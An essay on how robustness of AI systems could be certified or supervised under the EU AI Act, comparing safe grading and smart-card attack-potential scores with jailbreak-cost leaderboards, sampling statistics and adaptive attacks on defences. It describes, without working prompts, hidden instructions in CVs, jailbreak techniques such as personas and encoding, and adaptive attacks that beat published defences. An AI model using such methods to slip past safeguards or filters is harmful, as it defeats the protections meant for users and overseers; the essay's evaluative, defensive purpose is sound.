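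Suppose the provider of the CV-sorting tool set a limit that hidden text may change the ranking of at most 1% of CVs, and its tests found 0.4%. The developer of the language model then moves all its customers to a new version. If the provider repeats the tests and finds 3%, the tool exceeds its limit and the change is clearly substantial. If the result is still 0.4%, the change probably isn't. A rise to 0.8% is harder to classify, because attacks now succeed twice as often but the tool is still within its limit. In each case the provider has to repeat much of the work of a new assessment to find out, and the old tests may miss a weakness that only the new version has.

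The provider can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every CV. For example, adding an instruction to follow any formatting requests in the CV could make hidden instructions far more effective. If it did, the change would be a substantial modification even though the model itself is the same. A new prompt that made the tool rank current employees for promotion would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment, even if the tool resisted attacks as well as before. Correcting a spelling mistake presumably requires no new assessment, but a careful provider would still rerun its tests, since trivial changes in wording sometimes affect a language model's output.

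Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If the tool's provider fine-tunes the language model on past hiring decisions, the need for a new assessment again depends on how the change affects the tool. Fine-tuning may also shift responsibility for the model, depending on the extent of the modification and who controls the result, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Under an indicative threshold in Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

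For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold is 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so the company doing it takes on none of the duties of a model provider. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can undo refusals that the developer spent months training into the model. Although computing power is a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained new capabilities, it is a poor guide to whether the model has lost its safeguards.

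Defenders of certification can answer that the Act lets providers plan for change. In its first assessment, the CV tool's provider could state that it will adopt any new version of the language model that scores within set limits on specified tests. A switch that follows the plan would not be a substantial modification. It is unclear whether authorities will accept a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. If they do, the assessment will cover a procedure for approving versions instead of a single version, which is close to continuous supervision.

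Under the Code, a developer must update its Model Report when a change materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Such changes can include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and new ways customers use the model. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. The update requirement covers changes that the Act's definition can miss. For example, the developer may have to reassess an unchanged model if customers begin connecting it to their email.

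### When the product stays the same and attacks improve

The definition of a substantial modification does not cover new attacks. When a newly published attack works on 60% of CVs, nobody has modified the tool, so the provider does not need a new conformity assessment, and the declaration and CE mark stay in place. Any certificate from a notified body can be valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products.

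Article 15 applies throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer conforms, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. Supporters of supervision therefore exaggerate when they describe certification as a single test before sale. But these duties depend on the provider noticing an attack and admitting that it matters, and for most Annex III systems no outside body has ever examined the product.

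The Code deals with new attacks more directly. A developer must update its Model Report if new developments materially undermine its earlier evaluations, or after a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one. A successful attack on a competitor's model can therefore trigger a fresh assessment. However, the developer judges what is material, and it only has to complete the update within a reasonable time.

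Developers of the most capable models must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not materially changed. This exemption suits dangerous capabilities better than robustness, because a new attack can make an unchanged model's safeguards useless. The rule on undermined evaluations should then apply, but only if the developer decides that the attack is serious enough.

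### Safety cases

A report that has to be updated repeatedly is more useful if readers can see which conclusion depends on which evidence. They can see this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in fields such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil. To write one, they start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims that together support it, and attach evidence to each.

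Suppose a developer wants to release a chat model that knows a lot about diseases. The developer's main claim is that the model will not substantially help people without specialist training make a biological weapon. It supports this by claiming that the model refuses disguised requests, that a separate filter stops most dangerous answers that get through, and that staff find and block users who keep trying. The evidence is red-team results, the filter's error rates and records of blocked accounts.

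A reviewer can challenge each supporting claim, and also whether together they justify the main one. For example, if a user can write the request in a code that both the model and the filter miss, the two safeguards offer little more protection than one. When someone publishes such a code, the developer can see that two of its three supporting claims have failed and that the main claim now depends on blocking users in time, whereas a certificate would show only that the model had once passed.

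The Code comes close to requiring a safety case, because the Model Report must justify accepting the risks and describe what would invalidate the justification. OpenAI adopted the method under that name in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), treating safety cases as evidence-based arguments for safety. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. The review before internal use matters because several of the year's incidents involved unreleased models.

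Safety cases can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the type had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was already safe had undermined the safety case. An AI developer that writes a safety case for a product it hopes to sell will be tempted to make the same assumption. A review of the developer's safety case is therefore only as good as the reviewers' freedom to reject it, and reviewers inside the company would have to block their own colleagues.

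### The audits Illinois will require

A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits examine the developer every year, whereas outside evaluators under the EU's Code test a particular model and are not required in the two exempted cases.

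Auditors and evaluators tend to find different things. An auditor reading internal records may discover that a company skipped a promised test or relaxed a limit after seeing the result, while an evaluator may discover that the model gives dangerous answers to questions written in verse. If the Illinois auditors mainly compare a developer's conduct with its own safety plan, a developer with a weak plan can get a good report by following it. The audits are also a year apart, and a new attack can spread within days. An audit is better suited to checking whether a company can be trusted to run its own process, which matters a great deal in a system that relies on self-reporting.

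### Thresholds, pass marks and the missing presumption

Critics object that the developers the AI Office supervises set their own thresholds. The drafters considered including performance indicators but dropped them, and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says not to expect any in the final version. The Code requires developers to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, but each developer decides where the levels lie and which are acceptable.

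Supporters can reply that the AI Office receives every signatory's framework unredacted. Because it has so few companies to supervise, it can compare the frameworks, ask the most lenient developer to explain its choices and order that developer to reduce the risk. National authorities could hardly do this for every hiring tool on the market.

The reply assumes that the Office can check what developers tell it. Uuk reports that in an open letter in November 2026, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The five sample outputs in a Model Report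 are of limited help in checking developers' claims. If 1% of the answers in an evaluation were dangerous, five random samples would include a dangerous one only about 5% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, but it first needs a reason to be suspicious.

The Code also has no pass mark. A developer may not go ahead if it finds a risk unacceptable, but nobody has set the threshold. Certification currently has the same gap, since neither Article 15 nor the public drafts of the standards contain a figure. Supervision could fill it gradually. If the AI Office ordered one developer to strengthen a safeguard that users had defeated with a known method, other developers would learn that such a safeguard is not good enough. Until the Office makes and publishes such decisions, developers have to guess what it will accept.

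Signing the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity either. The *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a developer can keep every commitment and still be found to have broken the law. Signatories get a weaker assurance from the European Commission, which promises in its *General FAQ* on the Code to focus enforcement on whether they adhere to it.

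For robustness, this uncertainty has an advantage. If the Code carried a presumption of conformity and a new attack made its recommended tests obsolete, a developer that had run those tests could keep relying on them until the authorities proved that it did not comply. Without a presumption, the AI Office can immediately ask what the developer has done about the attack. Developers have less legal certainty as a result, which is easier to justify for a handful of very large companies than for a small firm selling one hiring tool.

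That small firm gains little from the supervision of its supplier. The developer sends its Model Report to the AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. The firm can complain to the Office about its supplier through a channel announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But it cannot support its own declaration of conformity by noting that the Office has not acted against the model in its product.

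## The case for certifying resistance to a stated effort

The maker of a hiring tool cannot show customers that its product resists every attack, and supervision of its supplier gives it nothing to show them either. A middle position is to certify that a product resists attacks up to a stated level of effort. The provider would state that level, an independent laboratory would check it, and nobody would claim that the product withstands attackers who put in more effort.

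Tests of current models give this idea some support. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested. These are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. A certificate saying that a model resists jailbreaks would have been false for all of these models. But Davies also found that developers had made the attacks much harder, and a certificate could record that difference.

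### How laboratories grade safes

Safe makers and insurers have long accepted that a burglar with enough time and the right tools can open any safe. A laboratory grades a safe under the European standard EN 1143-1 by breaking into it. The standard classifies safes, strongroom doors and strongrooms by their resistance to burglary, according to iTeh Standards' *Secure storage units* (2012).

The testers first study the manufacturer's drawings and choose the attack they expect to work fastest. The standard gives each tool a coefficient, which is higher for more powerful tools, and a basic value, a fixed number of points for using the tool at all. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe. The result is in resistance units:

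resistance value = (minutes of tool use × coefficient) + basic value

Suppose the testers cut through the side of a safe in 12 minutes with a tool that has a coefficient of 7.5 and a basic value of 10. The safe scores 12 × 7.5 + 10 = 100 units. For full access, grade II requires at least 80 units and grade III at least 120, so this safe can be grade II but not grade III. A lower minimum applies to making a hole large enough to reach through. An insurer can use the grade to decide how much cash it will cover in the safe, which ties the effort an attack takes to what the attacker would gain.

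### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) made them the basis of EUCC, an EU certification scheme that has applied since February 2025. Laboratories that use the standard estimate the "attack potential" needed to break a product. They assign points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product and equipment that an attack requires.

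For smart cards, such as bank cards, evaluators use the more detailed tables in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They score an attack once for finding it and again for repeating it on another card, assuming the second attacker is a different person who has the first one's instructions.

Suppose a laboratory extracts a secret key from a bank card by disturbing the chip with a laser. The points could be as follows.

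| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | Documents available under a confidentiality agreement: 2 | Public information: 0 |
| Access | Under 30 cards: 1 | Under 10 cards: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 14 | 10 |

The attack scores 24 points. If it is the easiest one the laboratory can find, the card resists attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential, which covers 21 to 24 points. "Moderate" begins at 25 and "high" at 31. A card gets no rating if the laboratory finds an attack that scores below 16.

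These scores involve judgement. ENISA expects testing a new chip at the highest level to take about three person-months, and evaluators may estimate an attack's duration without completing it. The developer can challenge their figures, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides. What counts as "too long" also depends on how the product is used. An attack that takes a week is useless if the bank blocks a lost card within days, but one that takes a year may be worthwhile if the card contains a key that the whole system shares.

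### What EUCC does about a new attack

EUCC doesn't allow self-assessment. A laboratory tests the product and a certification body reviews the results. The certificate normally lasts at most five years, and the holder must ensure that the products it sells are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested. Each year national authorities check a sample of at least 4% of certificates.

When the certificate holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it must analyse the effect on the certified product and, where applicable, recalculate the attack potential. If only attackers stronger than those the certificate covers could exploit the vulnerability, the certificate remains valid and the holder continues monitoring. If weaker attackers could exploit it and a remedy exists, the holder proposes the remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy exists, the certification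 body must withdraw the certificate.

The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days in the meantime, and a national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. The holder must tell its customers about the suspension and the reasons for it, except for details that would help attackers. Changes in the threat environment can also require a reassessment even if the product is unchanged, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarified what happens to the certificate afterwards. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the CV-sorting tool needs a new conformity assessment only if someone modifies it.

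EUCC's rules on changes would be harder to apply to a language model. The 2025 regulation classes a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, which calls for a new evaluation. Chip makers rarely issue such fixes, while the developer of a chat model may adjust its safeguards every week. EUCC can take account of a manufacturer's procedure for issuing patches, but the developer would need a procedure that also covered retraining. EUCC also certifies products, but a model that customers use over the internet may legally be a service.

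### A successful prompt can be copied

A burglar who has opened one safe knows where to cut the next one of the same model, but still has to bring the tools, make noise and spend most of the 12 minutes. By contrast, someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online, and thousands of people can paste it into the same model within an hour.

ENISA's tables already cover a similar case. If the attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, the laboratory gives no points for repeating the attack, because the instructions already contain the key. If the laser attack on the bank card had revealed such a key, the attack would have scored 14 instead of 24, and the card would have received no rating.

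Suppose an expert needs most of a month to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of prohibited requests, for a public chat model, using only public information and an ordinary computer. On the smart-card table, the search would score 9: 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. If experts in several fields worked for more than four months, the total would be 14. Neither total is high enough for the model to receive a rating, although few hobbyists would attempt the second search.

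This is partly because the table was made for chips, where attackers need laboratories and inside information. The general Common Criteria table gives up to 19 points for time alone, according to slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices. A table for language models would need its own weights. GlobalPlatform also warns that for connected devices "Scaling of attacks is catastrophic", and no choice of weights removes that problem. If finding a hidden text that fools the CV tool costs €5,000 and a website sells it to 1,000 applicants, the attack costs €5 per applicant.

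Attacks aren't always easy to repeat, though. A provider can block a published prompt, suspend accounts that use it or check users' identities. An applicant who can submit only one CV, and never sees the score, has little chance to experiment, but may be able to buy an account for the same tool to practise on. Smart-card evaluators have a similar concern about test cards with some protections switched off, and the score they assign depends on how hard such cards are to obtain. Anyone making an effort claim for the CV tool would likewise have to state whether the attacker could practise on a copy.

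### Scales for language models

Smart-card evaluators can give consistent scores because they share a record of attacks. Chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies compiled the catalogue in ENISA's document. It includes attacks that use lasers, voltage changes and measurements of power consumption. Evaluators have to consider every attack in it and look for others. Certification bodies hold more detailed descriptions of the attacks and examples of past ratings.

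Under EUCC, a product can normally get a certificate at the top two of the five levels of vulnerability analysis only if an agreed evaluation method exists for its type. The Commission's 2024 regulation recognises such methods in two broad fields, neither of which includes language models: smart cards and similar devices, and hardware in protective enclosures, such as payment terminals.

Researchers have tried existing security scores on language models, with mixed results. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents ratings of attacks under several systems. The average ratings for the first five attacks were all "Immediate" under a system for deciding how urgently organisations should act, so it did not help to rank them. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) compares two other systems and notes that only one includes the attacker's skill.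 *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) rates threats to AI assistants by equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and time, which are close to the factors used in the Common Criteria. It rates the risk that an attack poses to users, whereas a certificate would need to rate a product's resistance.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that there was no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and proposed one for cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in the work. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors add up scores on four axes:

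- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker can discover or obtain the technique.

The last two axes resemble ENISA's separate scores for repeating an attack and finding it. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero for discoverability, and a public one gets the full score. A jailbreak's score also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before then the jailbreak would have been severe, but today it scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale helps decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, but it doesn't measure how much effort it takes to break a given model.

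In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) come closer to the test for safes by estimating the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Working with FAR.AI, a research organisation, they collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, such as giving the model a persona or encoding the request. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. The July 2026 results follow.

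| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which warns that the figure is "not a certificate of safety". It is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists. Sampling theory covers how to draw such conclusions from tests with no successes.

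The differences between models are large enough to be useful to a buyer, but the cost of finding a jailbreak also depends heavily on the attacker. About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5, compared with about three in four of the expert's attacks. A cost figure therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has their software, so they call the figures a relative comparison, not an absolute price. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which are often more powerful. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood the attacks in the test, to help with cyberattacks.

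The test is better suited to setting a minimum. Timm and colleagues define a Minimal Standard, under which a model's safeguards should stop known or easily discovered combinations of these techniques from working reliably. Failing shows that the developer has left out defences that competitors already use, though passing doesn't show that the model is secure. This is a modest claim about effort, comparable to the lowest grade of safe, and a certification body could check it today.

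### When the cost of an attack suddenly falls

A laboratory can only measure the easiest attack it knows, which can be much harder than the easiest attack that exists. This was the case with HAWK, a digital signature scheme for checking that a message is authentic. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that a team including researchers at the university and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

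Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model mainly managed the project and was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea, a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure, but another worked out how to use it.

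For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work to recover a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38 operations. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but their keys would need to be twice as long to provide the intended strength.

Cryptographic schemes failed this suddenly before capable AI existed. Anthropic notes that SIKE, another candidate for a quantum-resistant standard, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the review was meant to find such flaws. But reviewers had two years and a precisely defined mathematical problem, and they still overestimated the effort an attack would take. A laboratory that spends three months on a language model has less time and a less precisely defined problem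 on which to base its estimate.

CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that by January 2026 red-teamers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a more powerful automated attack method. A certificate based on the January result would have needed a new test within weeks.

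AI also makes the points less stable. ENISA's table gives 5 points if finding an attack takes an expert and 2 if it takes someone proficient. With HAWK, the model supplied much of the expertise. An evaluator could instead count the model as equipment, perhaps as "bespoke" (5 points) because Mythos Preview was still unreleased (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). Once equally capable models go on general sale, they become specialised or standard equipment, worth 3 points or 1. The scores of many certified products could then drop at once, even though the products haven't changed. ENISA expects to revise its equipment tables as tools get cheaper, but it wrote them for microscopes and lasers, whose prices fall more slowly.

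Long scrutiny still provides some evidence of robustness. Anthropic's researchers also used the model to attack AES, the encryption standard that the US adopted in 2001. They made the best attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, and the full cipher remains unbroken. AES has kept the same design for 25 years, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. A language model that its developer replaces after six months doesn't have time to build up such a record, and its successor may fail in new ways.

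A certificate for a language model would therefore have to expire much sooner than EUCC's five years, and lapse if someone published an attack that takes less effort. Frequent renewals would require short evaluations. European standard EN 17640, described in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), offers a starting point because it sets evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task in advance. Using such a method, a laboratory could certify that two specialists had attacked the CV tool for 20 days without success. A buyer would then know how hard the specialists had tried, but could not conclude that a real attacker would need at least 20 days.

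## What sampling tests can show when an attacker chooses the input

If a laboratory runs 3,000 test documents through a product without a failure, it can estimate how often the product is likely to fail in future, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the test documents. An attacker chooses inputs to cause a failure, so a certification body needs to know how far the estimate still applies in that case.

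### The bound from a clean test

Suppose the provider of the CV-sorting tool draws 3,000 CVs at random from those its customers receive, and the tool handles all of them correctly. Call the true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the probability that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, the provider rules out any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

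(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the provider runs 3,000 tests without a failure, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the provider would need three million tests without a failure.

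The bound holds for next month's applicants if they write CVs much as last month's did. It doesn't cover an applicant who hides instructions in white text, because nobody in the sample did that. If the provider instead tested 3,000 hidden instructions drawn at random from a large collection, it would have a bound for applicants who also pick at random from that collection. A serious attacker would try several, drop the ones that fail and write new ones, so the bound wouldn't apply to them.

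### Two models with the same average

Developers usually set language models to pick words partly at random. A model may therefore refuse a request 999 times and answer it the next time, so an attacker who can repeat the request may eventually get an answer, and one is enough.

Suppose two chat models face the same 10,000 forbidden requests. Against model A, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, whatever the request. Model B always refuses 99% of the requests, but each attempt at the remaining 1% has a 10% chance of success.

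| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Requests answered at least once in 1,000 attempts each | About 6,300 | 100 |
| Average number of attempts to get an answer to the weakest request | 1,000 | 10 |

For model A, the chance of breaking a given request within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. For model B, 1,000 attempts are virtually certain to break each of the 100 weak requests and will never break the others. A test that tries each request once will find about ten failures in either model, so it can't distinguish them.

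Which model is safer depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who will accept any forbidden answer can find one of model B's weak requests and then get an answer in about ten attempts. Someone who needs the answer to one particular request will probably fail against model B, but will succeed against model A with enough attempts. A single average rate is therefore not a robustness claim, because it leaves out how the failures are spread over the requests and how many attempts the attacker can make.

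Real models show both effects. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once with randomness switched off, then 10,000 times with it on. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models with the same single-answer result differed by about 10 percentage points after repeated sampling.

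Another model graded the 10,000 answers to each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests as broken. But the same grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the rise for Llama.

Angell and colleagues also had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, a request about spreading xenophobia had a chance of about one in a million in its original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. A provider that tested only the original wording would have needed about a million attempts to see a harmful answer that an ordinary user could get by phrasing the request differently.

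### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer attempts. The simplest method is to estimate each request's attack success rate from 100 attempts and use it to calculate the result for 1,000. This is too optimistic, because if the attack fails all 100 times, its estimated success rate is zero and the method treats the request as safe however many more attempts are made.

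Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The assumption allows for requests whose rates are low but not zero. It leads to a simple formula for the share of requests that fall within N attempts, given the share that fell within n:

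share after N ≈ 1 − (1 − share after n) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from the spread of results across requests. Suppose the attack succeeded on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tried this with 159 harmful requests, three automated attacks, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had broken 92.6% of the requests and the other had broken 75.2%. A laboratory that chose between them by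 first-attempt results would have picked the attack that is less effective for a persistent attacker.

The fitted values hold only for one combination of attack, model, grader and set of requests. If an attacker uses a new method, the laboratory has to fit them again.

Reports also need to state what counts as a successful attack. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts two ways of counting a request as broken, either when any of several attempts succeeds or only when all of them do. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten succeeds 65% of the time, but all ten succeed only once in ten billion. The 65% matters to someone who wants dangerous instructions once, while the stricter count is more useful to someone selling a jailbreak that customers expect to work every time.

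### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A popular model receives far more requests than any laboratory can test. Engineers have a similar problem when they have to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of river levels. They use extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this to requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests about each substance. They measured the probability p that the tested model would give a harmful answer to each request, even for requests it normally refused, and converted p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones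 and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it to estimate how risky the worst request would be in a much larger one.

Forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were this close, and about a third underestimated the risk. Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for an event that nobody has yet seen. But it means that a forecast of 1% could represent anything from 0.1% to 10%, which is too wide a range to decide whether a product meets a limit of 2%.

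Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

Angell and colleagues measured each probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and divided the weight of each answer by how many times more likely the change had made it. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer once in ten times and the original would give it once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method requires the model's parameters, which the provider of the CV tool doesn't have.

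They then used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen requests, with good results. But they had split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so almost every unseen request was a rewording of one already in the sample. The results are therefore weaker evidence about requests on a new subject.

Just as a flood estimate assumes that the climate stays the same, Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. A developer can use their forecasts to predict what a million more users will do if they behave like the first thousand, but the forecasts don't cover a user who studies the refusals and changes approach.

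### Defences before and after attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much adaptation matters by retesting 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack that had not been adjusted to the defence. When attackers had plenty of computing power and could revise each attempt based on the last, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

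One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's instruction after any untrusted text so that the model keeps to its task. Known attacks succeeded against it about 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with known attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters that screen text for attacks. Three let through over 90% of attacks, and the best let through 71%. The defence MELON relies partly on attackers not knowing how it works. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when attackers lacked that knowledge and 95% when they had it.

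More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A laboratory that relied on the automated search would have wrongly passed almost a third of those scenarios.

The original near-zero rates may have been accurate for the listed attacks. If a defence stops 3,000 attacks drawn from last year's collection, the 0.1% bound holds for that collection. Here, a buyer could learn almost nothing from the bound about attacks by someone who had read the defence's documentation.

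Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Some of their attackers also saw information that outsiders normally can't, such as a filter's confidence score. Supporters of certifying resistance to a stated level of effort can therefore accept these results and reply that a defence which takes days of computing to break still stops casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters have this practical value, but they don't regard a defence as secure if someone can defeat it by renting a cluster of processors for a day. In their view, the most a test can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*"

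### What public contests measure

Public contests bring in more people, with more varied ideas, than any single laboratory can. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, held one with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March and April 2025. Participants attacked AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model.

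Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%. The published average is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session, and one session can contain several attempts. That average also combines two different rates, 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 27.1% for attacks hidden in material the agent reads. A certificate that quoted any of these four numbers without defining it would mislead a buyer.

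The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. These rates are high partly because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked. They apply to an attacker who starts with a library of successful attacks, which is realistic once people begin to share them.

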